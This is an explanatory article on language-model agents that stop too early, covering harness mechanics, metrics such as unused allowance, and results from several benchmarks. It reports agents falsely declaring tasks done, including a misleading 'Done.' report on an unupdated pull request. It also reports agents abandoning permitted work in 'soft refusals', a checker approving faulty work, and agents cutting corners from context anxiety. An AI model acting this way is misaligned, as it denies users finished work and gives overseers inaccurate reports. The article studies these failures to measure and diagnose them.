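# When AI agents stop too early: premature stopping, low persistence and unclear effort norms in language-model agents

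## How an agent's run ends and what counts as stopping too early

Language-model agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by using tools. They run commands, edit files, search the web or operate business software, with little or no help from a person. Agents often stop before the work is finished. One may abandon a task after a single error, or report success with half the job undone, even though most of its permitted time and computation remains. Researchers call this premature stopping or premature termination, and sometimes "laziness". It leaves users with unfinished work, and a score from a test run that stopped early may understate what the model can do.

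### The loop and the software around it

A language model only produces text. It reads and writes that text in tokens, chunks that are typically a word or part of a word. To turn the model into an agent, a program sends it a task and a description of the available tools. The model replies with a message that may contain a tool call, such as a command to run some tests. The program executes the call, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back, and the model uses the result to choose its next action. This cycle is called the agent loop. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the first instruction to the final state. The program around the model is called the harness (also called the scaffold). It supplies the prompts, tools and memory, sets the limits, and determines when the run ends.

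An agent can only stop by emitting text that its harness treats as a signal to end the run. Harnesses differ in which text they treat this way.

They also differ in how they count. A token budget is the most text, in tokens, that a run may read and write before the harness ends it, and the total climbs faster than newcomers expect because the model rereads the conversation at every step. If a conversation grows by 2,000 tokens a step, it is 200,000 tokens long after 100 steps, but the model has processed about 10 million. Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), counts all of them by default, according to AISI's *Setting Limits*, though an evaluator can choose to count only the output or a weighted mix. Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026), in *Agent in a Bottle*, charge their agents by a formula:

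cost = new input + (1/10) × cached input + 2 × output

Cached input is text that the model provider has kept ready from an earlier call. Under this formula, the 100-step run would count as somewhat over 1 million tokens if the cache held throughout, compared with 10 million under the plain count. A budget of "5 million tokens" therefore means little without the counting rule. The rule is also needed to interpret the unused allowance, which is the share of the permitted tokens, tool calls or other resource left when the agent stops.

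### How runs end

A run ends most clearly when the agent makes a submission, declaring its work final. AISI's *ReAct Agent* documents a basic agent that loops until the model calls a special submit tool. Other harnesses have an equivalent under another name, and a submission need not be a claim of success. *CodeActionBench* (2026), a test of agents that control robots by writing code, instructs them to call "done" when the task is complete or when they cannot proceed, and to attach a report and a claim of success or failure. In *Async-RBench* (2026), a benchmark of tasks whose parts run in parallel, the main agent's first "finish" call ends the run even if results are still on their way to it. The harness records what was left unfinished but does not prevent the run from ending.

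A run can also end because the model sends a message with no tool call. Some harnesses treat this as a sign that the agent has finished, but often it hasn't. AISI notes that models sometimes write that they are going to call a tool and then don't call it. By default, Inspect replies with an automatic continuation message, which prompts the model to proceed on its best judgement, or to submit if it believes the task is complete. Studies classify these endings differently. *Async-RBench* labels a reply without a tool call as an incomplete stop by the agent. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a study of coding agents that meet obstacles, groups runs that end after repeated text-only replies with runs that exhaust their budget, and classes both as endings imposed by the framework. The same behaviour could therefore count against the agent in one set of results and against the harness in another.

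Many harnesses handle a question to the user like any other message without a tool call. In a chat product someone answers the question, but an automated test may have no one to answer it, and the harness then either sends its stock continuation message or ends the run.

A run can also end by hitting a limit. Inspect lets an evaluator cap tokens, clock time, working time (which excludes waiting for a busy server), messages, model turns and money. A run that hits a cap still gets a score, but AISI warns that the score is nearly always "incorrect". The context window, the most text a model can take in at once, is another limit. Inspect's basic agent stops by default when the window fills up, but the evaluator can set the harness to drop old messages or use context compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the run with a summary.

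Finally, a run can go wrong for technical reasons. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, lists common problems in its guidelines on testing agents: crashes, incorrect token or time limits, and bugs that cut off part of the task instructions before the model sees them. In a table of scores, all of these look like failures by the agent.

### What stopping short looks like

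Giving up is the clearest case of stopping too early. *Knowing When to Stop* includes a fault in which a call to Git, the version-control tool, fails once. An agent that ends its run there without retrying the call has given up. METR's guidelines include a less obvious form, in which the agent settles for an easier version of the task despite having plenty of tokens left.

An agent can also declare a task complete when it isn't. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to update a pull request, a set of proposed code changes awaiting review. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done." It had done that work, but it had pushed to a new branch in the main repository, while the pull request tracked a branch in the contributor's own copy, so the pull request was not updated. The report was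 false, whether or not the agent intended to mislead.

Pausing for confirmation can also end a run too early, though it looks considerate. Suppose the task is to remove duplicate rows from a file and add up a column. The agent finds the duplicates, asks whether to delete them, and waits. If the test has no user to reply, it never produces the total. METR connects such pauses with a mistaken assumption that the model is an assistant and a human is doing part of the job. That assumption would usually be right in a chat product.

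The last behaviour is spending very little of the budget. Sonthalia and colleagues gave agents millions of similar items to process, too many to send to a large model one at a time, and 5 million tokens to build a more efficient method. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite opened the input file with a tool that showed the first 49 lines and a warning that the output had been cut. The agent treated those lines as the whole workload, wrote 49 answers and marked the task complete with nearly 4.95 million of its 5 million tokens unused.

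That run was also a false declaration of completion, and these behaviours often overlap. The categories describe what an observer sees in a log, not what caused it. For example, an agent that thinks the job has only 49 items has no obvious reason to spend 5 million tokens on it.

### When a stop is premature, and when it is right

Published definitions of stopping too early tend to be broad. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), which turns agent failures into checkable rules, reports premature termination when the last output does not meet the task's end requirements. That rule also covers agents that ran out of tokens or had an impossible task. *SHIELDA* (2025), a scheme for handling errors in agent workflows, uses a narrower definition: there is no explicit failure, but the agent ends the task before completing all the required steps because it misjudged partial signs of success. This definition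 excludes an agent that quits after one error.

An agent stops prematurely when it chooses to stop while work and resources remain and more effort could be expected to help. This definition is useful for reading evaluation results because it excludes exhausted budgets and impossible tasks but still includes quitting at the first error. Whether more effort could be expected to help is the hardest condition to judge, because it depends on what the agent could have known at the time. A retry can be worth making even if it would have failed.

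Many stops are correct and so fall outside the definition, such as when the agent has finished the task or can't finish it with what it has. *Knowing When to Stop* distinguishes temporary faults, which call for a retry, from persistent barriers, such as a read-only file system or a missing software dependency. When the agent meets a persistent barrier, it should check its options for recovery and then report that it needs outside help. The paper's harness gives the agent one tool for completing the task, with a flag to admit that the result is unverified, and another for escalating to a human. Asking for help is premature before the agent has gathered evidence or attempted a recovery. Once it has the evidence, asking is right, and carrying on regardless is the opposite fault, over-persistence.

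The agent may also need permission to act, and a log alone may not show whether it stopped too early. *AM-Bench* (2026), a study of agents working from incomplete instructions, distinguishes between a diagnosis, a proposed change and an applied change. An agent that investigates a fault, writes up a repair and stops could leave the same log in three different situations. If the user wanted a proposal, the agent has finished. If the user wanted the fault repaired and had already authorised the change, it stopped too early. If the change needed someone's approval, it was right to stop and ask.

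A run that the harness cuts off is a different case because the agent did not decide to stop. *CodeActionBench* treats the missing claim of success in such runs as missing data, because nobody knows what the agent would have concluded. Sonthalia and colleagues separate "budget-terminated" runs from those in which the agent marked the task complete. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long business workflows, analyses voluntary stopping only on final answers that agents submitted. The agent can still be partly responsible for a cut-off. In one run that Sonthalia and colleagues describe, GPT 5.6 Sol resolved to monitor its budget, then launched a script that labelled thousands of samples with sequential model calls, and soon ran out of budget. This is bad planning, which needs a different remedy from stopping too soon.

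### How much effort is enough

An effort norm is what a worker has been told, or assumes, about how much work a task deserves. For example, a person who gets eight hours for a work test knows roughly what the examiner expects. Handing it in after twenty minutes would look odd unless the answer were plainly perfect, but nobody expects the candidate to work through the night.

An agent given a program and told to "improve this score" has no target score at which the task is finished. The harness may allow 5 million tokens, but that limit doesn't settle whether the task deserves all of them or a hundredth. Inspect's default prompt gives an agent little guidance on when to stop. It describes the model as an assistant "attempting to submit the best possible answer" and tells it to submit once it has completed the task and has an answer. Read strictly, "best possible" would keep the agent working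 until it ran out of tokens, while "have an answer" would let it stop at the first one it found.

Evaluators usually have a norm in mind. In its guidelines, METR describes it as maximising the expected score after a given number of tokens, and lists aiming at something significantly different as a failure in its own right. An agent that has never seen the norm must guess it, perhaps from habits that suit short chats. In a later review of ways to measure ability, METR (2026) notes that people who expect to work for a week will likewise choose a different strategy from people who expect to work for a day. It recommends telling both humans and agents their budget and the scoring rule, but says the size of the effect in practice is unclear.

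For some tasks, even the amount of work is unknown at the start. *Forage V2* (2026) calls a task "open-world" if its completion boundary is not given in advance, such as "collect all products in this category". An agent that has found 300 products can't tell whether it is 95% or 30% done, because it also has to discover the total. Whoever sets the task can often supply some of the missing information. *AM-Bench* advises users to describe the deliverable and how to recognise completion, and to add a stopping rule for further search if cost or delay matters, but it has not tested this advice.

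### What a score measures when the agent can stop

In METR's review, an agent's score on a task is a function s(x) of its expenditure x, in tokens, time or money. In a test with budget B, an agent that works until the budget is gone scores s(B). An agent that chooses to stop at some smaller x scores s(x), but this score is usually reported as the result for budget B. The reported score therefore depends both on the curve s, which reflects what the model can do with that harness, and on the stopping point x, which reflects how long it chose to try. The stopping point depends on the agent's persistence, its tendency to keep working until the task is complete or the resources are spent.

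Stopping early lowers the score by s(B) − s(x), but nobody observes this difference because the rest of the run never took place. If the curve is flat beyond x, the agent saved budget and lost almost no score. If it is steep, the score may be a poor guide to the agent's ability. An evaluator can't always recover s(B) by making a stopped agent continue, because the curve can depend on the budget the agent expected. A run extended after the fact may not match one that was planned for B from the start.

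AISI's *More compute, more capability* argues that if the score is still rising when the budget cuts the agent off, the reported figure is a lower bound, and a failure may only mean that the budget was too small. The remedy in that case is a higher cap, but it is much less clear that a higher cap would make any difference to an agent that leaves most of its allowance unused. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents keep building on their own earlier code, notes that its failed runs cannot show whether a larger budget would help, because the agents seldom used the budget they had.

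Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can, through prompts, tools, harness design and sometimes further training. In its guidelines, METR aims for a score that represents what a model could do with a plausible amount of elicitation, and sorts failures by how readily elicitation would fix them. Default behaviour is what the model does unless its instructions or harness change it. A low score can describe the default accurately and still greatly underestimate the model's capability. A company running an agent overnight on its standard settings should care mostly about the default. Anyone judging whether a model could help with a cyberattack needs the score after elicitation, because an attacker can also rewrite the prompt.

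## Finding early stops in logs and transcripts

An evaluation can produce thousands of runs, more than anyone will read, and a table of scores shows only which ones failed. A script can extract from the logs how each run ended, how much of its budget the agent had used and how much of the task it had completed. These facts narrow the search to runs in which the agent may have stopped too early. Someone then has to read the transcripts of those runs, which are the full records of messages, tool calls and results, to find out why the agent stopped.

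### Why each run ended

The harness should record why each run stopped and keep that reason separate from the score, as *Async-RBench* does. The recorded reason should at least distinguish stops the agent chose from stops forced by any limit on the run. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), which tests agents in simulated physical environments, records three endings: the agent files a report, the run reaches its step budget, or the agent makes too many invalid actions. Without a label for the third ending, those runs would look like early stops because they end before the step budget runs out, even though the agent was still trying to act.

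Counting how episodes end can show whether higher limits might change a model's results. *Mind2Act World* (2026), a benchmark of robots handling objects in simulation, gave each model 450 episodes in its standard setting, with limits on decisions and on simulated time. Gemini-4-Argon chose to stop in 409 of them and hit a limit in 4, so higher limits would hardly affect its results. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash chose to stop in 175 and hit a limit in 210, so higher limits might change its results. The count doesn't show how many of Gemini's 409 stops were premature, because an agent that has finished the job also chooses to stop.

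### Unfinished work and unspent budget

The next step is to calculate the unused allowance:

unused allowance = (B − A) / B

B is the budget and A is the amount the agent had used when the run ended, both counted the same way. An agent that stops after 50 of 200 permitted tool calls has an unused allowance of 75%.

A large unused budget is weak evidence of an early stop by itself, because an agent that solves a task quickly also leaves most of its budget unused. In *Multi-step SWE*, the median failed step used only 24–37% of its time budget for six of the models. But when the same model both passed and failed the same step, its passing and failing sessions lasted about equally long (median ratio 1.05), so successful sessions must often have left a lot of time unused too.

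Finding early stops also requires a measure of progress. If a task has G parts that a program can check separately, and g of them are complete at the end, completion is g/G. G has to include the parts that the agent never reached. Otherwise an agent that finishes one page out of 81 and quits would score 100%. *Async-RBench* does this for events that never reach the main agent because it ended the run early, scoring them zero and keeping them in the denominator.

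The evaluator can then consider the two measures together. Low completion with little allowance left suggests that the agent struggled or wasted its allowance. High completion with plenty left may mean that it overlooked a final requirement. Low completion with plenty left is the most suspicious combination. Liu and colleagues define it as less than 25% of the work done with more than 50% of the allowance unused.

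In one of their runs, GPT-5.6 Sol had to review and publish 81 linked pages of project documentation, with an allowance of 1,715 tool attempts. It submitted a final answer after 172 attempts, with 11 pages completed. The harness returned a neutral confirmation prompt, with instructions that confirming would end the task and sending more actions would continue it. The prompt gave no hint that pages were missing. The agent submitted a second final answer without using another tool.

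completion = 11 / 81 = 13.6%

unused allowance = (1,715 − 172) / 1,715 = 90.0%

The agent had been making about 16 attempts per page. At that rate, all 81 pages would have taken roughly 1,270 attempts, well within the allowance. This projection is rough because later pages depend on earlier ones and may take more attempts. Lost context is not an obvious explanation for the early stop either, since the run had not yet reached its first context compaction.

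### Early stops in SkillHorizon

An unused allowance is easier to interpret when the budget fits the task, and SkillHorizon was designed to make it fit. Its tasks chain together business activities in seven simulated environments, including finance, logistics and manufacturing, so that later activities need the outputs of earlier ones. Before any model attempts a task, a scripted reference policy completes it through the same public tools. This proves that the task is feasible and measures its size, as the number of tokens in the policy's tool calls and their results. The 1,050 tasks fall into five equal bands, which run from 64K to 1M of these reference tokens. The allowance for a task is

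B = R + E/2, rounded up

where R is the number of tool calls in the reference run and E is the number of those calls that carried out business operations. Because E can't exceed R, the allowance is at most about one and a half times what the reference policy needed. An agent with more than half of it left has therefore made fewer than about three-quarters of the reference policy's calls. Successful agents rarely get by on so few. The median successful run used between 1.08 and 1.12 times the reference number, depending on the model.

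Five models attempted every task once, which gave 5,250 runs. Of the 2,826 that failed, only 169 had exhausted their allowance. Another 2,558 ended when the agent submitted a final answer that the evaluator rejected. The table groups these rejected answers by band. "Flagged" means less than 25% complete with more than 50% of the allowance unused.

| Reference workload | Failed final answers (measured / all) | Flagged, all models | Gemini 3.8 Flash: median unused | Gemini 3.8 Flash: flagged | GPT-5.6 Sol: median unused | GPT-5.6 Sol: flagged |
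|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64K | 206 / 208 | 2.4% | 18.1% | 0.0% | 8.7% | 0.0% |
| 128K | 406 / 412 | 5.2% | 24.3% | 15.9% | 12.0% | 1.6% |
| 256K | 518 / 543 | 15.3% | 44.7% | 36.6% | 14.5% | 3.0% |
| 512K | 609 / 653 | 31.4% | 90.8% | 67.3% | 25.9% | 16.0% |
| 1M | 706 / 742 | 54.0% | 96.1% | 83.0% | 53.9% | 48.1% |

The rise from 2.4% to 54.0% isn't explained by missing measurements, the choice of cut-off or the greater number of failures on larger tasks. Measurements are missing for 113 of the 2,558 answers, including 36 in the largest band, 1M. The share at 1M would be 51.3% if none of those 36 met the definition and 56.2% if all of them did. Changing the cut-off for unused allowance to 40% gives 58.9% at 1M, and changing it to 60% gives 47.5%, while both give 2.4% at 64K. Because larger tasks produce more failures, each band's percentage is based on a different group of answers.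 But as a share of all 1,050 runs in a band, flagged answers still rise from 0.5% to 36.3%.

Gemini 3.8 Flash changed the most. In its failed final answers, median completion fell from 66.7% in the smallest band to 1.2% in the largest, so at 1M it typically stopped when it had barely begun. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the median fell from 66.7% to 17.1%. The other three models also stopped early. Subtracting Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol from the total leaves about 137 flagged answers out of 335 at 1M, or 41%. All these figures describe a model in a particular harness, and GPT-5.6 Sol did far better on a 50-task subset in a different harness.

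### Why an early finish is not a diagnosis

*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) found a pattern similar to SkillHorizon's, which looks like a shortage of persistence, but explained it differently. The study tested 14 models on 47 simulated cases of patient advocacy, such as getting a new walker for someone with two insurance plans. The agent begins with a short brief and a few contacts. It must find out who pays, who prescribes and who supplies, get the patient's consent where necessary, and complete the arrangements within 150 actions. The prompt shows how many actions remain.

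Each model ran each case three times, for a total of 1,974 runs, and 1,053 of them did not reach all the required outcomes. The agent ended 744 of these (71%) by calling the "finish" tool with required work still open. Only 219 reached the action limit. In 97% of the early finishes, the agent had changed something in the simulated case, so few were refusals to start. Gemini 3.7 Flash took the fewest steps of any model, about 46 per case, and all 87 of its incomplete runs ended before the action limit.

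Vasudevan and colleagues then gave two of the models a complete, workable route through each case in the opening prompt, keeping the tools and action limit the same. The share of runs that reached all required outcomes rose from 38% to 97% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 52% to 98% for Muse Spark 1.2. On the stricter test, which also requires the agent to follow the rules on consent and evidence, their scores rose from 29.8% to 91.5% and from 44.0% to 97.2%, respectively. They conclude that these models mainly struggle to find the route, and that a larger action budget is unlikely to help models that stop early.

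The work the agents left undone fits this explanation. In 688 of the 834 incomplete runs that did not hit the action limit, the agent had not obtained a fact, document or confirmation that it should have. For example, an agent that hasn't found out about a supplier can't detect that an order to that supplier is missing, so it may treat the task as finished.

However, the experiment doesn't fully separate inability from low persistence. A complete route removes the need to search, but it also shows the agent how much work there is. The agents had actions left when they stopped, and some might have found the route by asking more people. Testing that would require an agent that keeps searching without being given the answer. Until someone runs such a test, a log that shows an agent stopping voluntarily with work undone and budget left could mean that it gave up, didn't know what else to do or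 thought it was done.

### Reading the flagged transcripts

Some flagged runs are quick to explain from their last message. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a study of agents on research tasks, describes a run by qwen3.7-max that lasted four turns and about 65 seconds. The recorded stop reason was "end_turn", which shows only that the model ended its turn. The last message shows that the agent treated the end of a stage as a point to hand back to a user. The agent reported that it had completed the first stage, a hypothesis, and was "Ready for your next instruction." It had written no experiment code, and it scored zero.

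Most transcripts are longer and less explicit. The UK AI Security Institute described a systematic attempt to read them in *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* (2025). Nine models, released between February 2024 and May 2025, attempted each of 71 cybersecurity puzzles ten times, producing 6,390 transcripts. Staff first read a sample of failures from ten tasks by hand, then compared simple counts across the whole set, and finally used another language model to look for particular statements in a smaller sample.

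The manual reading revealed behaviour that the institute calls "eventual soft refusals". Three of the models would make an initial attempt and then stop engaging, in one case with a message that ended "Thank you for your participation, and goodbye!" They declared the task impossible, gave the user directions, asked for help, or summarised their progress and made no further tool calls.

Checking for unused tokens would not have identified these agents. The harness ended a run only when the agent submitted the correct answer, filled its context window or used 2.5 million tokens. Whenever the agent sent a message without a tool call, the harness replied with a message prompting it to continue, so an agent that had given up kept using tokens to say goodbye. Agents that refused outright also kept using tokens. In about 30% of one model's runs, the transcript was around 800 messages long, and 95%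 of the model's messages were variations on "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that".

A better signal in such a harness is the share of an agent's messages that contain a tool call. An agent that follows the instructions should score close to 100%, but three of the models scored below 75%. On ten puzzles that no model solved, the institute's plots showed long commentary messages coinciding with gaps in tool use, which is consistent with agents giving up partway through. The scan for particular statements also suggested this. The AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a shorter account of the study, reports that several agents described the task as unsolvable in about 30% of their messages. The two newest models in the study almost never did so, which makes the rates a poor guide to current systems, though the method remains more useful.

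When an agent says it can't continue, its reason still needs to be checked against the environment. One model said it couldn't continue because it had no access to the critical program files. It gave up too soon if the files were there, but it was right to stop if a fault in the setup had left them out.

Automated reading can cover more transcripts, but someone has to check the labels it produces. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) give an example from another set of cybersecurity tasks, on which a model had scored unexpectedly low. They first searched for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", which found a few refusals but missed others because models phrase refusals in many ways. They then had a language model sort each transcript into one of four categories, from no refusal to complete refusal. On 400 samples that people had also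 labeled, the model's answers matched the human labels 99.0% of the time.

While reviewing those results, they noticed that some models abandoned the task, claiming it was unsolvable or the environment was broken. They widened the category of "indirect refusal" to include this. The 99.0% figure seems to apply to the earlier definition, so it is weak evidence that the classifier can recognise an abandoned task. The widened category also mixes agents that avoid a task with agents that try and then give up. An evaluator looking for early stops would do better to label abandonment separately.

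Dubois and colleagues offer several precautions that apply here. The evaluator should:

- read some transcripts that the classifier did not flag, since checking only the positives can't reveal what it missed;
- make the classifier cite the lines behind each label, because classifiers sometimes report content that isn't there;
- split long transcripts into smaller pieces;
- validate again after changing the classifier's model.

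The UK AI Security Institute likewise got more reliable results by scanning single messages than by scanning whole transcripts. This cost about £30 per statement for 90 transcripts.

Consistent labels can still be wrong. For example, a classifier might label every polite closing message as "gave up" every time it runs. *Transect* (2026), which presents a system that turns long transcripts into reports linked to their sources, warns that a reliable judge is not necessarily valid, and that using language models for this work leaves researchers many choices that can affect the result.

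### Where the figures mislead

The method is weakest when a task has no partial credit. In a puzzle with a single hidden answer, an agent one command away from success and an agent that has done nothing both score zero. The evaluator can still use the stop reason and the unused allowance, but has to read more transcripts to judge progress.

Partial credit can also be too coarse. SkillHorizon scores its research tasks by the number of review rounds completed. The smallest tasks have three rounds, so an agent that completes one reaches 33% and isn't flagged. The largest have five or six, so one round is 20% or less and counts as low progress. The 25% threshold also misses some early stops. In 656 runs, the agent completed at least three-quarters of its goals but not all of them, and any of those runs that stopped with budget left could also be premature.

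Evaluators can also misread a run if they forget one of its limits. In *BABA-Bench*, early finishes and the action limit account for 963 of the 1,053 incomplete runs, which leaves 90 unaccounted for. The harness also caps each run at 300 model responses, and an agent can use responses on its memory tool without using any of its 150 actions. A run that hit this cap could have many unused actions even though the agent had not decided to stop. *Async-RBench* has more limits, with 100 responses for the main agent, 40 for each subagent and a shared cutoff of 5 million tokens. The safest approach is to calculate the unused allowance for every limit and use the smallest, because the agent was closest to hitting that limit.

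Averages can also hide early stops. In *BABA-Bench*, a third of Muse Spark 1.2's runs used all 150 steps and the others averaged about 69, but the overall average was 96. Pooling tasks of different sizes has a similar effect. GPT-5.6 Sol used a median of 82.3% of its allowance over all its SkillHorizon runs, the highest of the five models, but in the largest band its typical failed answer left more than half unused. A plot of each run's completion against its unused allowance, with points coloured by stop reason, would show both patterns.

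## Working out why the agent stopped

Logs can show that an agent chose to stop with work undone and budget left, but they rarely show why. At least seven causes are plausible, and they need different remedies. For example, a larger context window won't help an agent that is waiting for a user to reply. Several causes may also act in the same run. Controlled experiments support some of these causes, while the evidence for others is mostly what developers noticed while building products.

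### Handing back to the user

Chat models learn from conversations in which the model answers, then stops and waits for a person to reply. An agent built on such a model may likewise stop and wait after finishing one stage of a task.

The clearest example is the qwen3.7-max run that ended with "Ready for your next instruction." There was no user to give one. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* had each agent work alone through six stages, from the first idea to a review of its own report. The study's 800 runs averaged about 92 steps, but this run ended after four turns.

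The evidence for this cause is thin. It consists of transcripts like that one and the impressions of people who run evaluations, including METR's. None of it compares the same model before and after chat training, which would be a direct test.

The habit of pausing for a user can't explain every early stop either. When GPT-5.6 Sol submitted 11 of 81 pages in SkillHorizon, the harness prompted it to confirm the submission or continue working, and it confirmed. If it had only paused for a user, it would have had good reason to continue.

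### Misjudging the size of the job

An agent can also stop early because it underestimates the size of a job and mistakes the part it has finished for everything the user asked for. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did this when it treated the first 49 lines of a file as the whole workload.

An engineer at Anthropic saw a milder version while building harnesses for long coding runs. When given a prompt of a few sentences, the coding agent started work without writing a specification, and its application had fewer features than one built from a separate planning agent's specification. In one case, the planner turned a one-sentence request for a retro game maker into a list of 16 features. The engineer described the unplanned runs as "under-scoped", but gave no counts. It is debatable whether the agent misread anything, since nobody had told it how many features to build and a small application is a fair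 reading of one sentence.

Agents can also treat a stated limit as the amount of work to do, even when the work isn't helping. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) tested agents on questions for which the search source kept returning useless results. Agents that knew they had 8 actions tended to answer at the eighth. When the researchers doubled the budget, the agents answered at the sixteenth and made roughly twice as many calls to the failing source, with no gain in success.

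### Believing that nothing more can be done

Some agents stop because they conclude the task is impossible, and others because they think the work is already good enough. PaperBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of agents' ability to replicate research papers, recorded both kinds.

The best experiment on the first belief uses the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the work. In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) gave six models 270 of these puzzles, with up to 12 disks. A panel of language models then searched the six models' reasoning for statements that the task was too long or complex to complete within the model's limits.

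| Model | Share of failures in which the model gave up, citing its limits |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% |
| o4 Mini | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% |

The researchers think these statements are mistaken because every puzzle fits within the models' output limits, typically 60,000 to 128,000 tokens. It is less clear that the largest puzzles fit. A 12-disk solution has 4,095 moves. If each move takes about ten tokens, listing them would take about 41,000 tokens, leaving a model with a 60,000-token limit little room for reasoning.

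Attempts that contained such statements were about 15 percentage points less likely to succeed, after allowing for the model and the number of disks. This is only a correlation. The model might have written the statement because it was already failing.

Igbinedion and colleagues therefore tried to change the behaviour. They trained a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, on correct solutions to puzzles with even numbers of disks, leaving out any solution that talked about running out of room, and tested it on odd numbers. With 7 disks, the rate of detected statements about running out of room fell from 0.63 to 0.34, but accuracy rose only from 3.3% to 6.7%, or one more puzzle out of 30. With 5 disks, accuracy rose from 76.7% to 83.3%. The largest gain came on a different puzzle, finding the shortest path across a 5×5 grid, where accuracy rose from 3.3% to 30.0%. Training on all correct solutions, including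 those that mentioned limits, raised accuracy on the grid to 23.3% but cut it on the 5-disk puzzles to 46.7%. Training can evidently reduce the belief to some extent, but the belief accounted for few of the failures at 7 disks.

There is less direct evidence on the second belief, that the work is good enough. Sonthalia and colleagues compared the scores of their agents' cheap methods with the underlying model's score when it answered the questions itself. Of 60 runs, 48 fell clearly below the model's score, and only 21 of the 60 ran out of budget, so at least 27 weak runs ended for some other reason, usually because the agent marked the task complete. Agents are also poor judges of their own work. The Anthropic engineer watched a checking agent find real faults and then talk itself into approving the work.

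The reason an agent gives for stopping may not be the real one. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, agents rarely acted on their own judgement that a source was useless. When the researchers allowed the agents to answer without evidence, one small model, Qwen3-8B, stopped earlier, but its stopping point was still unrelated to the evidence.

### Expecting to run out of room

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its behaviour as its context window filled. The model began summarising its work and hurrying its decisions, and it sometimes cut corners or left tasks unfinished with ample room remaining (Nolan, 2025, *‘I think you’re testing me’*). Cognition called this "context anxiety". The model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, but gave very precise figures.

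Cognition's remedy also served as a test of why the model took shortcuts. Cognition switched on a mode with a 1-million-token window but capped actual use at 200,000 tokens, and the shortcuts stopped. The model could never use the extra room, so the change presumably came from the model's estimate of its limit. This was a developer's trial without a published comparison of runs, but it is stronger evidence than an impression because Cognition changed one thing and observed the result.

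Anthropic saw the same problem in Sonnet 4.5. Compacting the context did not fix it, because the same agent carried on with a shortened history. The company's harness had to use resets instead, which cleared the context and started a fresh agent with notes on the state of the work. According to the engineer's account, the next model tested, Claude Opus 4.5, "largely removed" the behaviour. *Scaling Managed Agents* goes further, saying the behaviour was gone and calling the resets "dead weight".

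The problem may have returned in a different form. Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026), in *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, gave four recent models a tool for compacting their own history and warned them when the window was nearly full. With a 64,000-token window, GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro mostly compacted and carried on, while Claude Opus 5.5 mostly acknowledged the warning and gave its final answer. Across all window sizes, Claude used the tool in only 4% of tasks, while the others used it in 42–53%. With small windows, Claude scored worse than when the harness did the compacting.

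This differs from what Cognition saw, because the warning was true. Wrapping up is more reasonable when the agent really is near its limit, although Opus had a tool that would have let it continue.

Devoto and colleagues also found that models compacted their context as if space were running out when most of the window was still free. Their standard prompt told models to consider compacting only when the window was 85% full. Without that instruction, Opus 5.5 first compacted when a 128,000-token window was a median of 16% full, and Kimi K3 at 29%. In windows of that size and above, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro then scored about 8 points lower than when the harness did the compacting. GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5 showed no comparable loss.

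Devoto and colleagues also use "context anxiety" for this early compaction, while Igbinedion and colleagues use the term for a model's statements that a task exceeds its limits. Comparing rates of context anxiety requires checking which behaviour the researchers counted, because an agent that compacts early is still working.

### Misjudging time and spending

An agent might stop because it estimates that it has worked for hours or that the remaining work will take hours more. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, an August 2026 study from the MATS research training programme, measured how well two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, estimate their own running time.

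In the first experiment, the agents had to rebuild programs from a compiled copy and its documentation. Each agent wrote down an estimate in minutes before it started.

| Agent | Mean estimate | Mean actual time | Estimates within a factor of 1.5 | Mean share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 99 min | 85 min | 64% | 65.1% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 72 min | 17.5 min | 1% | 60.5% |

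Claude's estimates look accurate mainly because its runs happened to last about as long as its usual guess. Both agents tended to guess about an hour and a half regardless of the task. The study measured this using the slope of estimated against actual duration on logarithmic scales, where 1 would be perfect and 0 would mean the same guess every time. The slope was 0.24 for Claude and 0.19 for Codex.

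The authors then assembled 235 tasks from 18 benchmarks and removed the time limits. Claude Fable 5 overestimated its running time by a factor of 3 and GPT-5.6 Sol by a factor of 7. Among runs that scored at least 95%, the factors were 3.1 and 9.9, so unfinished work doesn't explain the error. The estimates were worst for short tasks and were close to the actual running time only for tasks lasting several hours.

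The agents were much better at judging elapsed time afterwards. With a clock tool they were almost always right, and without one, in the same session, they were only a few percentage points off. Much of this accuracy came from reading timestamps in their tool output, and the error doubled when the researchers removed the timestamps from reconstructed transcripts.

None of this shows that bad estimates make agents stop, and some of the evidence suggests they don't. GPT-5.5 expected to need 72 minutes but stopped after 17.5, so it did not simply work for the time it had estimated. In a later round on the same kind of task, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped after about 30 minutes, almost regardless of how complex the program was. Opus 5 worked for a median of 93 minutes and scored 96.8% to Sol's 82.0%. A stopping time that barely varies with the task looks more like a default than the result of an estimate.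 The harness may be part of the cause, because GPT models took about 2.5 times as many turns in Claude Code as in Codex.

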